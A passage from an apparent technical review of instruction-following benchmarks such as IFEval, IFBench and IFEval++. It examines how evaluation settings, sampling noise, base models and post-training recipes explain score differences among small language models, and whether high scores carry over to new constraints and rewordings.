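However, Ettinger and colleagues found that models that reason at length degenerate quickly at the low temperatures used to test OLMo 2. They therefore tested all their post-trained models at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95, which also worked for models that answer directly. Setting the temperature to 0 for every model for fairness puts reasoning models at a disadvantage.

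The test software's limit on answer length can also change a score. If the software cuts an answer off, the answer loses any required closing phrase and may miss a minimum word count. A reasoning model may run out of tokens before it starts its answer. A cutoff can also raise a score by stopping a rambling answer before it exceeds the maximum length the prompt allows. The effect should be largest for models that write long answers, so a limit that makes no difference to one 8B model could lower another's score by several points.

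### Leftover reasoning text

Models that reason before answering usually put their reasoning between special tags, and the harness should remove it before checking the constraints. If it doesn't, a comma in the reasoning can make a comma-free answer fail a rule against commas. Leftover reasoning can also help an answer that is too short pass a minimum word count.

*Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) compares its training method, RACE, with an earlier one, EvoLM, using Qwen3 8B. The researchers found that the default settings of the Olmo 3 evaluation suite checked constraints against everything the model wrote, including its reasoning, so they scored only the final answers. This gave 77.6 for EvoLM and 78.2 for RACE. They warn that neither figure is comparable with the IFEval score in the EvoLM paper, which came from the default settings.

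This conflicts with Ettinger and colleagues' report that they removed reasoning before scoring. The behaviour may depend on the software version or on how a model marks its reasoning. It should not affect the comparison of seven 7B and 8B models, because the team tested models that answer directly and turned off Qwen3's reasoning mode.

### Changes in software and test data

Harnesses and benchmarks change, often without a new name. Pyatkin and colleagues describe IFBench as a set of 300 prompts, while Stanford AIMS Lab's *IFBench* page lists results on 294. Six prompts can shift a score by at most about 2 points, but that is as large as some of the differences developers report.

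Benchmarks that use a language model as the judge are more vulnerable to measurement effects. Yang and colleagues switched their AlpacaEval judge to GPT-4.1 for later experiments because OpenAI had retired the GPT-4 version they were using. At the setting used throughout the paper, CPO has a length-corrected win rate of 26.57 per cent with the old judge and 33.97 per cent with the new one. Its average answer length also differs between the two tables (1,879 and 1,702), so the judge may not be the only thing that changed.

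IFEval needs no judge, so it is more reproducible than AlpacaEval as long as testers keep everything else the same.

### Conflicting scores for the same model

These causes should show up as different published scores for one model, and they do:

| Model | Tester | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 Instruct (size not stated) | Pyatkin and colleagues | 61.7 | 16.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B Instruct | Ettinger and colleagues | 72.2 | 26.7 |
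| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | Pyatkin and colleagues | 74.7 | 31.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | Ettinger and colleagues | 73.4 | 28.4 |
| Tülu 3 8B | Pyatkin and colleagues | 82.4 | 28.9 |
| Tülu 3 8B | Peng and colleagues | 79.7 (strict, prompt level); 83.8 (average of four) | – |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning off | Ettinger and colleagues | 86.3 | 29.3 |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning off | ZTE | 82.6 (strict, prompt level) | – |
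| Qwen3.5 4B | Qwen | 89.8 | 59.2 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | Liquid AI, October 2026 | 92.5 | 38.2 |

The Tülu 3 scores are probably consistent. 82.4 lies between the strict prompt-level score and the average of all four scores, about where one would expect the loose prompt-level score. The 3.7-point difference for Qwen3 8B could also come from different scoring methods.

The difference in OLMo 2's scores is harder to explain. Both papers come from the Allen Institute for AI and share several authors, yet their scores for the model differ by about 10 points on each test. A general change in the institute's software is probably not the cause, because the two papers report nearly the same scores for Qwen2.5. Pyatkin and colleagues may have tested a different size of OLMo 2, which also exists in 1B and 32B versions, but they probably used the 7B version, since the other models in their experiment have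 7 or 8 billion parameters.

This uncertainty affects how much IF-RLVR appears to improve OLMo 2 Instruct. It brought the model's IFEval score to 74.5, a gain of 12.8 points from a starting score of 61.7. If the starting score were 72.2, the gain would be only 2.3 points.

The score of 32.35 that Yang and colleagues report for Llama 3 8B Instruct also looks wrong. Han and Huang got 48.8 from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, a close relative, just by fine-tuning it on a public dataset. Meta's instruction-tuned model should not be 16 points worse. The strict prompt-level score is the lowest of the four, but that can't explain the whole gap, because the loose score is only 39.56. A missing or mismatched chat template could lower the score this much, as it did for the 3B model in *The Price of Format*, although the scores alone don't prove it.

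Reported IFBench scores for Qwen3.5 4B differ by 21 points, more than the 16-point IFEval gap between the best and worst models in the Olmo 3 comparison. Even one company's figures can vary. Liquid AI gave Qwen3.5 4B 92.5 on IFEval in October 2026 but 86.2 in its comparison of vision models.

### How much of a gap could be chance

Two testers with identical setups would still get different scores if they used different prompts. When a model passes a share *p* of *n* prompts, the standard error of its score is

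SE = √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

The standard error of an 80 per cent score on IFEval's 541 prompts is √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 541), or 1.7 points. For a 30 per cent score on IFBench's 300 prompts, it is 2.6 points.

The difference between two scores has a larger error than either score alone because both are uncertain. If the scores are independent, the standard error grows by a factor of √2, to 2.4 points on IFEval and 3.7 on IFBench. The usual 95 per cent standard requires a gap 1.96 times that size, so two models need to differ by about 5 points on IFEval or 7 on IFBench before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The threshold is lower near the top of the scale, about 3 points for two models scoring around 92 per cent.

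Many reported improvements are smaller than this. CPO raised the strict score of Llama 3 8B Instruct by 2.8 points, which Yang and colleagues took as confirmation that their method helps with instruction following. At scores this low, the threshold for independent samples is 5.6 points.

Averaging three runs, as the Olmo 3 team did, reduces the error from random decoding but not the error from the choice of test prompts.

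Comparing many models also raises the risk of finding a difference where none exists. Seven models make 21 pairs, and if all seven were equally good, about one pair on average would still differ significantly at the 95 per cent level by chance.

### Comparing models prompt by prompt

The 5-point threshold is too strict when both models answer the same prompts, as they nearly always do. Prompts that are hard for every model or easy for every model add to the uncertainty of each score but don't show which model is better. A paired test avoids this problem by counting only the prompts on which the models differ.

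Let *b* be the number of prompts that only model A passes, and *c* the number that only model B passes. The gap is (*b* − *c*) ÷ *n*, and its standard error is

SE = √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² ÷ *n*) ÷ *n*

Suppose A passes 433 of the 541 prompts and B passes 417, which gives scores of 80.0 and 77.1. Treated as independent samples, the scores have a gap of 3.0 points with a standard error of 2.5, so it could easily be chance. Now suppose the prompt-by-prompt results look like this:

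| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A passes | 405 | 28 |
| A fails | 12 | 96 |

The models differ on only 40 prompts, and A wins 28 of them. The standard error falls to 1.2 points, so the same 3-point gap is about 2.5 standard errors wide and unlikely to be due to chance.

The advantage of pairing depends on how often the models fail the same prompts. If A alone had passed 78 prompts and B alone 62, the gap would still be 16 prompts, but the standard error would be 2.2 points and the result would be inconclusive. Pyatkin and colleagues found that the models they sampled for their DPO data mostly passed and failed the same prompts, which suggests that pairing would often help.

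A paired test needs the result for every prompt, but most developers publish only totals. Stanford AIMS Lab publishes per-prompt IFBench results in a grid of models against prompts, but the grid has only one row, a reference run that scored 28.1 per cent. Anyone could run the test if the grid included a second model.

### 256 models on 20 prompts

Some evaluations have far fewer prompts than IFEval. In *When Models Can't Follow*, Young, Gillins and Matthews (2025) tested 256 models on 20 prompts each on 14 October 2025. They started with all 331 models on OpenRouter, which offers models from many companies, and kept those that could name the capital of France. They set the temperature to 0 and the time limit to 10 seconds, and used a program to compare each answer with the expected output.

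The models passed 43.7 per cent of the tests overall. One model passed all 20 tests, and ten passed none. The pass rate was lowest, at 12.0 per cent, on tests that involved changing strings of letters, such as reversing part of a word. Young and colleagues conclude that size alone does not determine how well a model follows instructions.

Twenty prompts are too few to rank models. At a score of 50 per cent, the standard error is 11 points, and two models' scores, treated as independent samples, must differ by about 31 points to be significant at the 5 per cent level. Even a perfect score is weak evidence, since a model that passes 86 per cent of such prompts would get all 20 right about one time in 20.

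The noise can be seen directly in the scores for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which appears in the results twice, once through a free listing and once through the standard one. It passed 17 prompts one time and 15 the other, even at a temperature of 0. That difference moved it from joint fifth place to joint seventh.

The content of the prompts is a bigger weakness. Ten of the 20 only require the model to copy a given text exactly, and two others include the expected answer. "Prime After 10000" includes an instruction to output 10007, so the model does not have to find a prime number. Young and colleagues nonetheless find it surprising that models did better on this test than on reversing letters, which they consider simpler. Some of the reported figures are also inconsistent. The pass rate for removing words with repeated letters is 14.8 per cent in the text and 5.5 per cent in a table.

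The study tested 256 models, so the pass rate for each prompt is fairly precise, with a standard error of about 3 points. This makes it good evidence that most models on OpenRouter could not reverse five letters and add brackets when asked to output only the result, but it can't show which of two 8B models is better at following instructions. The ten scores of zero are also suspicious, because half the prompts only required copying. Some of those models may have wrapped every answer in extra text, which would be another measurement problem.

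### Gaps that remain in one setup

Large gaps remain in the Olmo 3 comparison, where one team tested every model in the same way. On IFEval, for example, Qwen3 8B and Apertus 8B differ by 14.9 points, and Olmo 3 and OLMo 2 differ by 13.4. If measurement explained most of the differences between models, these gaps should have shrunk. Both are more than twice the threshold for independent samples, and a paired test would probably make them even clearer.

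The IFBench results are less decisive. The 11.9-point gap between the best and worst models is larger than chance would normally produce, but chance could explain Olmo 3's 5.6-point lead over OLMo 2 unless a paired test rules it out.

A defender of the measurement view can answer that even a shared setup, such as the Olmo 3 team's, may suit some models better than others. The team's trouble with Rnj-1 shows how large the effect can be, but the team noticed that problem because its scores disagreed with the developer's. Its IFEval score for Qwen2.5 is within 1.3 points of the one from Pyatkin and colleagues, and its score for Qwen3 8B is within 4 points of ZTE's.

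Training experiments are stronger evidence against this view. Switching to the Tülu 3 SFT mixture raised one base model's IFEval score by 30 points, and IF-RLVR later raised a Tülu 3 checkpoint's score by 11. The Allen Institute for AI tested each model before and after the change, so a difference between testers can't explain the gains.

Measurement is therefore a good explanation for most gaps of a few points and for some much larger gaps between scores from different papers, but not for the gaps of 10 to 15 points that remain when one team tests every model.

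## Whether the base model or the later training explains more

Two finished models usually differ in both base model and post-training, so comparing them can't show which difference caused the gap in their scores. Researchers can separate the causes by applying the same post-training recipe to several base models, or by comparing several assistants trained from the same base model.

### One recipe on three model families

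Pyatkin and colleagues trained models from three families with IF-RLVR, in which a program rewards answers that meet the constraints. From each family, they used both a base model and an assistant that had already been post-trained. The Llama assistant was Tülu 3, which is built on Llama 3.1 8B.

| Starting model | IFEval before | IFEval after | IFBench before | IFBench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
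| Tülu 3 8B (after DPO) | 81.1 | 92.2 | 25.2 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 74.7 | 89.1 | 31.3 | 45.9 |
| OLMo 2 Instruct | 61.7 | 74.5 | 16.7 | 44.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B base | – | 88.2 | – | 54.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B base | – | 87.8 | – | 53.7 |
| OLMo 2 base | – | 70.4 | – | 46.6 |

The gap between the best and worst of the three assistants barely shrank on IFEval, from 19.4 points to 17.7, but on IFBench it fell from 14.6 points to 1.3. The IFEval result supports the view that pretraining sets the limit, while the IFBench result counts against it.

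OLMo 2 gained about as many points on IFEval as Tülu 3 and Qwen2.5, but it started from a much lower score. Training therefore removed only a third of its failures, compared with nearly 60 per cent of theirs.

The convergence on IFBench is less certain than the scores suggest, because with only 300 prompts, a real difference of up to about 8 points could be missed by chance. When Pyatkin and colleagues started from base models, OLMo 2 scored about 7 points lower than the other two.

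The runs from base models give the cleaner comparison because those models had not already been post-trained in different ways. In those runs, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 finished within half a point of each other on both tests, although different companies pretrained them on different data. For this pair, the choice of base model made no visible difference.

This close agreement may be partly luck. Pyatkin and colleagues also trained base Qwen2.5 on single-turn prompts in their experiment on conversations, and that run scored 79.9 on IFEval instead of 87.8. They do not explain the 8-point difference.

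All these runs used the same kind of prompts, constraints and reward, but their settings differed. The base models reasoned before answering and could write up to 10,240 tokens, while the assistants were limited to 2,048. Comparing a base model with the assistant from the same family therefore mixes the effect of earlier post-training with that of reasoning. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* similarly allowed four times as many tokens for models that reasoned first, and doubled their learning rate.

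The results also cover only constraint following. After IF-RLVR, the model trained from base Qwen2.5 met constraints about as well as a finished assistant but was otherwise of little use as one, scoring 1.1 on AlpacaEval and 15.3 on GSM8K, compared with 21.3 and 83.2 for Tülu 3.

### Why OLMo 2 finished lower

The paper's text lists the third base model as Qwen3 8B, but its table lists OLMo 2. The table is probably right, because other testers scored Qwen3 8B at 82.6 or higher on IFEval, about 20 points above this model's starting score.

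If Pyatkin and colleagues used the 1B version of OLMo 2 instead of the 7B, size could explain the whole gap. In *Fixing It in Post* (2025), Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues fine-tuned models of 1.7 and 8 billion parameters on the same SFT mixture, and the smaller one scored 14 points lower on IFEval. But OLMo 2 Instruct matched 7B and 8B models on IFBench, which would be surprising for a 1B model.

Context length is unlikely to be the main reason OLMo 2 finished behind. OLMo 2 can handle 4,096 tokens at a time, far fewer than the other two models. This could have hurt it in the runs from base models, where answers could be longer than that, but it should have mattered much less in the runs from assistants, where answers were limited to 2,048 tokens. OLMo 2 finished behind by almost the same margin in both, 17.8 points in the first and 17.7 in the second.

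Earlier post-training might have taught the Instruct version habits that reinforcement learning could not undo. This explanation is also unlikely, because the base version had no such habits and still finished lower than the Instruct version on IFEval.

The Allen Institute for AI pretrained OLMo 2 7B on about 4 trillion tokens, while Meta used about 15 trillion for Llama 3.1 and Alibaba up to 18 trillion for Qwen2.5. The amount of data can't fully explain the differences in robustness, since the 7B Olmo 3 Think model scored 88.2 on IFEval after at most 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining. The kind of data may matter more, but no experiment has isolated its effect.

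Pyatkin and colleagues developed the training recipe mainly on Tülu 3, so OLMo 2 might have needed a different learning rate or more steps. They did not report testing either change.

OLMo 2 Instruct's starting scores may be about 10 points too low, judging by the Olmo 3 team's results for the 7B version. If the same measurement fault had also lowered the final scores, the model's true IFBench score would be about 55, well above the other assistants' scores. More likely, any fault disappeared during training, for example because the model learned the expected answer format. In that case, only the starting scores are unreliable.

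Pretraining is the best remaining explanation, though an unsuitable training recipe could produce the same pattern. Neither fully explains why OLMo 2 did as well as the others on unfamiliar constraints but much worse on the IFEval constraints it had been trained on. A generally weaker model should have scored worse on both tests. OLMo 2 may have trouble with a few constraint types that are common in IFEval, but the paper breaks down scores by type only for Tülu 3 and Qwen2.5.

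### A recipe in which models supply their own labels

In *Instructions are all you need*, Ren, He and colleagues (2025) applied another reinforcement-learning recipe to several model families. The recipe needs neither human labels nor a stronger model as a judge.

One training method uses GPT-4o to add up to five constraints to each of 3,000 instructions. Code checks the constraints that it can, such as a JSON format. For others, such as a cheerful tone, the method trains a small classifier on pairs of answers. The answer written with the constraint in the prompt counts as meeting it, and the answer written without it counts as failing. The classifier then estimates whether a new answer meets the constraint. The reward averages the results over all the constraints in a prompt.

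The training set also contains easier versions of each prompt, with one constraint, then two, and so on. Without them, a model that rarely met all five constraints would seldom get a useful reward.

| Model | IFEval before | IFEval after | CFBench before | CFBench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 73.8 | 83.0 | 34.0 | 40.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 73.9 | 78.9 | 47.0 | 52.0 |
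| Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct | 43.6 | 65.2 | 22.0 | 29.0 |

Llama and Qwen started level on IFEval, but Llama gained almost twice as much from training. On the broader CFBench, both improved by a similar amount and Qwen stayed 12 points ahead. Which model looks better after training therefore depends on the test.

Llama's larger gain on IFEval may not be real. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) measured 80.6 for the same Llama model, nearly 7 points more than Ren and colleagues did, although both used the loose prompt-level score. Their score for Qwen2.5 was 74.7, within a point of Ren and colleagues' score. If Llama started at 80.6, it gained only 2.4 points, less than Qwen.

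The two Qwen models are a better guide, because they belong to one family. Training removed 38 per cent of the 1.5B model's IFEval failures and 19 per cent of the 7B model's. The weaker model therefore benefited more, although it still finished 14 points behind. In the experiment with Olmo 3 checkpoints, by contrast, the most thoroughly pretrained model gained the most from reinforcement learning.

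The recipe was not exactly the same for every model. Ren and colleagues describe the model as generating its own supervision, so label quality may differ between models. Each assistant had also already been through its own post-training, and the experiment can't separate the effect of that training from the effect of the base model.

### Different assistants on one base model

Llama 3.1 is useful for the reverse comparison because several teams turned the same base weights into assistants. Lambert and colleagues tested three of these assistants in the same setup: Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct, Tülu 3, and Hermes 3 from Nous Research. They used IFEval and IFEval-OOD, which has a similar structure but entirely different constraints.

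| Assistant | 8B: IFEval | 8B: IFEval-OOD | 70B: IFEval | 70B: IFEval-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 80.6 | 26.1 | 88.0 | 34.5 |
| Tülu 3 | 82.4 | 24.3 | 83.2 | 27.8 |
| Hermes 3 | – | 19.4 | 76.0 | 24.6 |

At 8 billion parameters, Meta's assistant and Tülu 3 are effectively tied on IFEval, with scores in the low 80s. IF-RLVR later raised Tülu 3's score to 92.2, so the low 80s were not the limit of Llama 3.1, the base model they share.

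Teams' training choices can matter a lot even when the base model is the same. At 70 billion parameters, Hermes 3 scored 12 points lower than Meta's Llama Instruct on IFEval and 10 points lower on IFEval-OOD, though both share a base model. The 12-point gap is more than twice the threshold for chance on IFEval. At 405 billion parameters, the order on IFEval was again Llama Instruct, Tülu 3 and Hermes 3, with scores of 88.4, 86.0 and 81.9.

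Further training can also make a good assistant worse at following constraints. Nvidia built its 70B Nemotron model by further training Meta's finished assistant. Lambert and colleagues report that the AlpacaEval score rose from 33.4 to 66.1, while the IFEval score fell from 88.0 to 79.9. Pretraining can't explain these changes, because both models share Meta's pretraining and post-training.

The comparison keeps size, architecture and pretraining fixed, but it does not show which part of post-training caused the gaps, because each team used its own data, methods and computing budget. Lambert and colleagues were also testing their own model, Tülu 3, and had used IFEval during development. On IFEval-OOD, which they had kept out of development, Tülu 3 came second at both sizes.

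The same tests included an 8B model, Magpie, which scored only 38.8 on IFEval. Including it would make the spread at 8B much larger, but the results do not list its base model.

A strong base model doesn't guarantee a strong assistant either. *SmolLM2* (2025) reports that Hugging Face's SmolLM2 base model beat other leading base models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. But when the company fine-tuned it on public instruction datasets, the result was weaker than the instruction-tuned versions of those other models. Hugging Face then built a new dataset, SmolTalk, part of which is devoted to following constraints.

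### From Llama 3.1 to Llama 3.3

None of these comparisons tests whether an assistant obeys an instruction consistently. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests this with nine variants of every IFEval prompt. Three reword the prompt, three add an instruction that should not interfere, and three change a detail such as the word limit. The paper's measure, reliable@10, is the percentage of cases in which a model passes the original and all nine variants.

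Llama 3.1 70B Instruct scored 57.1 on this measure and Llama 3.3 70B Instruct scored 71.0. With 541 cases, a 14-point difference is almost five standard errors, so chance is not a plausible explanation. On the original prompts alone, Llama 3.3 scored 92.1, at most 7 points more than Llama 3.1. Most of the improvement was therefore in consistency, which an ordinary IFEval score does not measure.

Dong and colleagues attribute the difference between Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3, which have the same number of parameters, to training methodology, but they do not say what the two models have in common. Meta released no new base model with Llama 3.3, which suggests that it reused the Llama 3.1 base. If so, the whole gain came from later training, but if Meta continued pretraining that base first, some of the gain may have come from the extra pretraining.

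In an experiment that leaves no such doubt, Dong and colleagues also fine-tuned two copies of Qwen2.5 7B Instruct for 312 steps each. They trained one on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, and its consistency fell slightly. They trained the other on varied versions of IFEval prompts, with answers from Llama 3.3 70B that had passed the checks, and its reliable@10 score rose above 45.

Both copies started from the same model, so the choice of data must explain their different results. However, the targeted prompts came from the same source as the test, and the researchers removed only those that exactly matched prompts in the test. The second copy may therefore have become more consistent only on IFEval's tasks.

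### How far the two causes interact

The two causes would be easy to separate if a given recipe added the same number of points to every base model. For base models A and B and recipes 1 and 2, the interaction is

*I* = (*S*A1 − *S*A2) − (*S*B1 − *S*B2)

where *S*A1 is the score of base model A after recipe 1. If *I* is 0, the choice of recipe matters equally for both. Djuhera and colleagues trained two base models on four SFT datasets with the same software and tests, so their results can fill in this formula. TuluTalk is their own selection from the Tülu 3 and SmolTalk mixtures.

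| SFT data | Llama 3.1 8B: IFEval | SmolLM2 1.7B: IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 12.5 | 23.9 |
| Tülu 3 | 74.1 | 60.3 |
| SmolTalk | 74.5 | 56.8 |
| Orca | 57.7 | 35.2 |
| TuluTalk | 74.8 | 60.9 |

Replacing the Tülu 3 data with the poorer Orca data lowered Llama's score by 16.4 points and that of the smaller model, SmolLM2, by 25.1, so the interaction *I* is −8.7. If these are prompt-level scores, the standard error of *I* is about 4 points, so the interaction is probably real but its size is uncertain.

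The base model and the later training both had large effects in this experiment. Changing the dataset moved the scores by up to 17 points for Llama and 26 for SmolLM2, and changing the base model moved them by 14 to 23. The choice among the three better datasets hardly mattered for Llama. However, the base models differ nearly fivefold in size, so the base model probably matters less between models of equal size than this experiment suggests.

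SmolLM2 had the higher IFEval score before SFT but the lower score afterwards with every training dataset. A base model's IFEval score is therefore a poor predictor of how well it will follow instructions after SFT.

Ren and colleagues' results show a different kind of interaction. They compared their method with three others on Qwen2.5 7B Instruct and on a 7B Qwen model that reasons before answering. The four methods ranked in the same order on both models, but the best one raised the first model's score by 5.0 points and the second's, which had started 12 points lower, by 10.0. In this case, a developer could have used one model to choose the best method for the other, but not to predict how much it would help.

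Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest test of similarly sized models in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape*. They fine-tuned 12 base models of roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters on 1,000 examples from each of ten datasets, and reported results for ten of the models, including Llama 3, Mistral, Qwen2.5 and the first OLMo. They tested knowledge, mathematics, code and general conversation, but not compliance with constraints that a program can check.

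The datasets affected the models in broadly similar ways, and five underlying patterns accounted for over 90 per cent of the variation in how scores changed. But some models improved with almost any data, while others barely improved. Two datasets could have similar effects on one model and opposite effects on another. Models from the same family responded most alike.

Harada and colleagues also found that a dataset tended to help more when the base model already predicted its text well (low perplexity). Perplexity was a better guide to the benefit than the dataset's similarity to the test. This is one reason the effects of the base model and later training could interact, because pretraining determines which later examples a model finds predictable. If the same holds for constraints, a developer who copies the best recipe for Llama may get less from it on a base model with different pretraining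 data.

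## Whether good scores carry over to new constraints and new wording

Many developers train their models on the same 25 types of constraint that IFEval tests, so a model with a high score may have learned to follow instructions in general or only those 25 types. Two 8B models with equal IFEval scores could behave very differently when a user asks for a constraint the test doesn't cover.

### How IFBench keeps its constraints new

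Pyatkin and colleagues built IFBench to separate these two possibilities. Some of its 58 constraint types came from people outside the team, who described constraints they had tried with language models. The team wrote the rest to cover core skills, and kept only types that a Python function could check. The types fall into seven groups: counting, ratios, words, sentences, format, copying and custom. One type requires every *N*th word to be in French, and another requires the response to use every standard punctuation mark, including the interrobang (?!).

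The tasks are also new. The 300 prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and were all held back from its public release. A model's training data is therefore unlikely to include either the task or the constraint. Human annotators checked that each constraint suited its task, so that a request for a summary, for example, would not come with a rule about code.

IFBench is scored the same way as IFEval and differs only in its constraints. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two leading models of early 2025, scored below 50 per cent on IFBench, while some models with only 2 billion parameters were already scoring over 80 per cent on IFEval. Pyatkin and colleagues conclude from this gap that most models overfit to IFEval, meaning that they have learned its constraint types so specifically that the skill carries over poorly to others.

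### Overfitting or harder constraints

A low score on a new test can also mean that the test is harder. Pyatkin and colleagues chose challenging constraints, and *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) describes IFBench as "newer and more challenging". If keeping a fixed ratio of statements to questions is harder than avoiding commas, even a model whose skill carried over fully to new constraints would score lower on IFBench.

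Constraint types differ in difficulty. *Instruction-Following Evaluation in Function Calling for Large Language Models* (2025), which adapts IFEval to requests that a model sends to other software, left out letter-case constraints, which form a whole group in IFEval, because models often got 90 to 100 per cent of them right. Difficulty also varies within IFBench. Before IF-RLVR, Tülu 3 8B scored 45.3 on the counting constraints, 35.2 on format, 13.3 on sentences and 7.0 on words. All of these types were meant to be new to the model, so unfamiliarity alone is a poor explanation for the spread.

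IFBench prompts have fewer constraints on average than IFEval prompts, which should make IFBench easier, if anything. According to *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026), 305 IFEval prompts have one constraint, 179 have two and 57 have three. In IFBench, 256 prompts have one constraint and 44 have two. A model that met each constraint 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, would pass about 85 per cent of IFEval prompts and 89 per cent of IFBench prompts.

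Qwen3 8B and Olmo 3 both scored well below what their IFEval results would suggest if IFBench were simply a harder version of the same test. Under a simple model of test difficulty, if one language model has twice another's odds of passing an easy prompt, it also has twice the odds of passing a hard one. In the Olmo 3 comparison, Qwen3 8B had 2.3 times the odds of Qwen2.5 7B on IFEval (86.3 against 73.4 per cent). Qwen2.5 scored 28.4 on IFBench, so Qwen3 should have scored about 48, but it scored 29.3. The same calculation for OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 gives about 45 for Olmo 3, which scored 32.3. Both predicted scores are rough estimates.

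The difficulty of a group of constraints also depends on how a model was trained. After IF-RLVR, the model built on base Qwen2.5 7B scored between 67.0 and 71.1 on all four groups, whereas Tülu 3's scores had varied widely between them. Words and sentences, by far Tülu 3's worst groups, were no harder for this model than counting. The model was not trained on any of IFBench's constraint types, though it did reason before answering.

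The experiment on number ranges also suggests overfitting, because models did worse on a familiar constraint when only the number in it was new. Overfitting and the greater difficulty of IFBench probably both contribute to the gap in scores. Testing a model that had trained on neither set of constraint types would help show how much each contributes. If its IFBench score were also about 50 points below its IFEval score, difficulty would be the better explanation.

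### What IFBench can and cannot predict

IFBench seems to measure something that carries over to other tests. *ComplexIF* (2026) introduces a benchmark of longer conversations with several constraints, and compares seven open models' results on it with their IFBench scores. The rank correlation (1 means an identical order) was 0.82 for IFBench's strict prompt-level scores and 0.93 to 0.96 for its other three scores. The models that changed places had IFBench scores so close that the differences between them could be due to chance.

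The scores themselves carried over less well. Each model's ComplexIF score was 46 to 67 per cent of its strict prompt-level score on IFBench. Conversation length did not seem to be the reason, since it had no effect between 4 and 10 user turns.

Goldstein and colleagues point out that IFEval and IFBench have no constraints on content, and that every constraint applies to the whole answer. Neither test covers, for example, a request for a short introduction followed by a detailed second section. Pyatkin and colleagues concede that some of their constraints may seem unnatural, because they chose only ones that code can check.

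IFBench's constraints are no longer new, either. Anyone can download the 58 constraint types and their checking functions, and some developers have trained models specifically to raise their IFBench scores. A result such as the 73.0 that Liquid AI reports for LFM3-1.7B is therefore harder to interpret than the scores from 2025, when the test came out.

### Ten versions of one prompt

IFBench tests new constraints, while IFEval++, which Dong and colleagues used to compare Llama 3.1 with Llama 3.3, mostly keeps IFEval's constraint types and varies the prompts. For example, one original prompt asks for a blog post of at least 400 words on how to get a good night's sleep. A reworded version asks for a "blog-style article" with the same minimum length. Another adds an instruction to separate paragraphs with a single blank line, and a third changes the length to around 450 words.

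A language model wrote these variants, so some could have been faulty. A second model checked each one, using a prompt that included the scoring functions' code. In a trial with 3,000 deliberately flawed prompts, it missed only three. It also flagged some of IFEval's original prompts, and the researchers corrected the ones that were flawed or ambiguous before testing any models.

The measure, reliable@*k*, gives no partial credit:

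reliable@*k* = 1 if all *k* answers pass, and 0 otherwise

The reported score is the average over all 541 cases. When *k* is 1, it is the ordinary IFEval score, and when *k* is 10, it covers the original prompt and all nine variants.

The table gives results for the small models. Each of the three middle columns combines the original prompt with three variants of one kind, and the last column gives the drop from IFEval to reliable@10 as a percentage of the IFEval score.

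| Model | IFEval | With rewordings | With added instructions | With changed details | reliable@10 | Drop (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 87.6 | 79.5 | 72.8 | 69.9 | 58.8 | 32.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 85.2 | 74.5 | 67.8 | 65.4 | 52.1 | 38.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 75.8 | 64.7 | 57.1 | 53.8 | 41.4 | 45.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 73.0 | 60.1 | 50.5 | 50.6 | 34.8 | 52.3 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 71.5 | 55.1 | 49.4 | 46.2 | 34.0 | 52.5 |
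| Qwen3 0.6B | 58.0 | 41.4 | 33.3 | 34.2 | 22.2 | 61.8 |

Qwen3 0.6B had the largest relative drop of the 46 models tested. The score of GPT-5, the most reliable of them, still fell 18.3 per cent, from 95.9 to 78.4.

The differences between models of similar size grow under this stricter measure. Qwen3 8B leads Qwen2.5 7B by 14.6 points on IFEval and by 24.0 on reliable@10. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B are too close to separate on IFEval, but Llama leads by 6.6 points on reliable@10, slightly more than chance would normally produce. Dong and colleagues let models reason before answering if they could, which favours Qwen3 because Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 answer directly.

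Rewording a prompt lowers scores less than adding a harmless instruction or changing a detail, for every model in the table. Changing a detail may lower scores partly because the new constraint is harder, as with IFBench. For example, "around 450 words" is harder to satisfy than "at least 400". In a separate test on Qwen3 8B, Dong and colleagues took 48 prompts with word limits and varied the requested number from 50 to 800 in steps of ten. Changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" made many answers fail, and results were most erratic when the prompt said "around".

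### Why failures cluster

Qwen3 0.6B is far more consistent than its score of 22.2 may suggest. It passes 58 per cent of the original prompts. If it had the same chance on every variant and its failures were independent, it would pass all ten versions in 0.58¹⁰, or 0.4 per cent, of cases. That would be about 2 of the 541 cases, but it passed about 120.

Its failures therefore cluster on particular prompts. The model can handle some requests in almost any form and nearly always gets others wrong. If the clustering were complete, reliable@10 would equal the IFEval score of 58.0. The actual result falls between complete clustering and none, so there are also prompts where small changes determine whether the model succeeds.

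Some of this inconsistency appears even when the prompt stays the same. Dong and colleagues also gave models each IFEval prompt ten times at a temperature of 1, and counted the share of prompts that a model passed every time:

| Model | One attempt | Same prompt ten times | Ten different versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 73.0 | 53.0 | 34.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 87.6 | 71.0 | 58.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 92.1 | 85.6 | 71.0 |

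The ten different versions caused more failures, even though the models in that test always picked the most likely token, which ruled out failures from random sampling. A tester who only repeats the same prompt will overestimate how consistent a model is.

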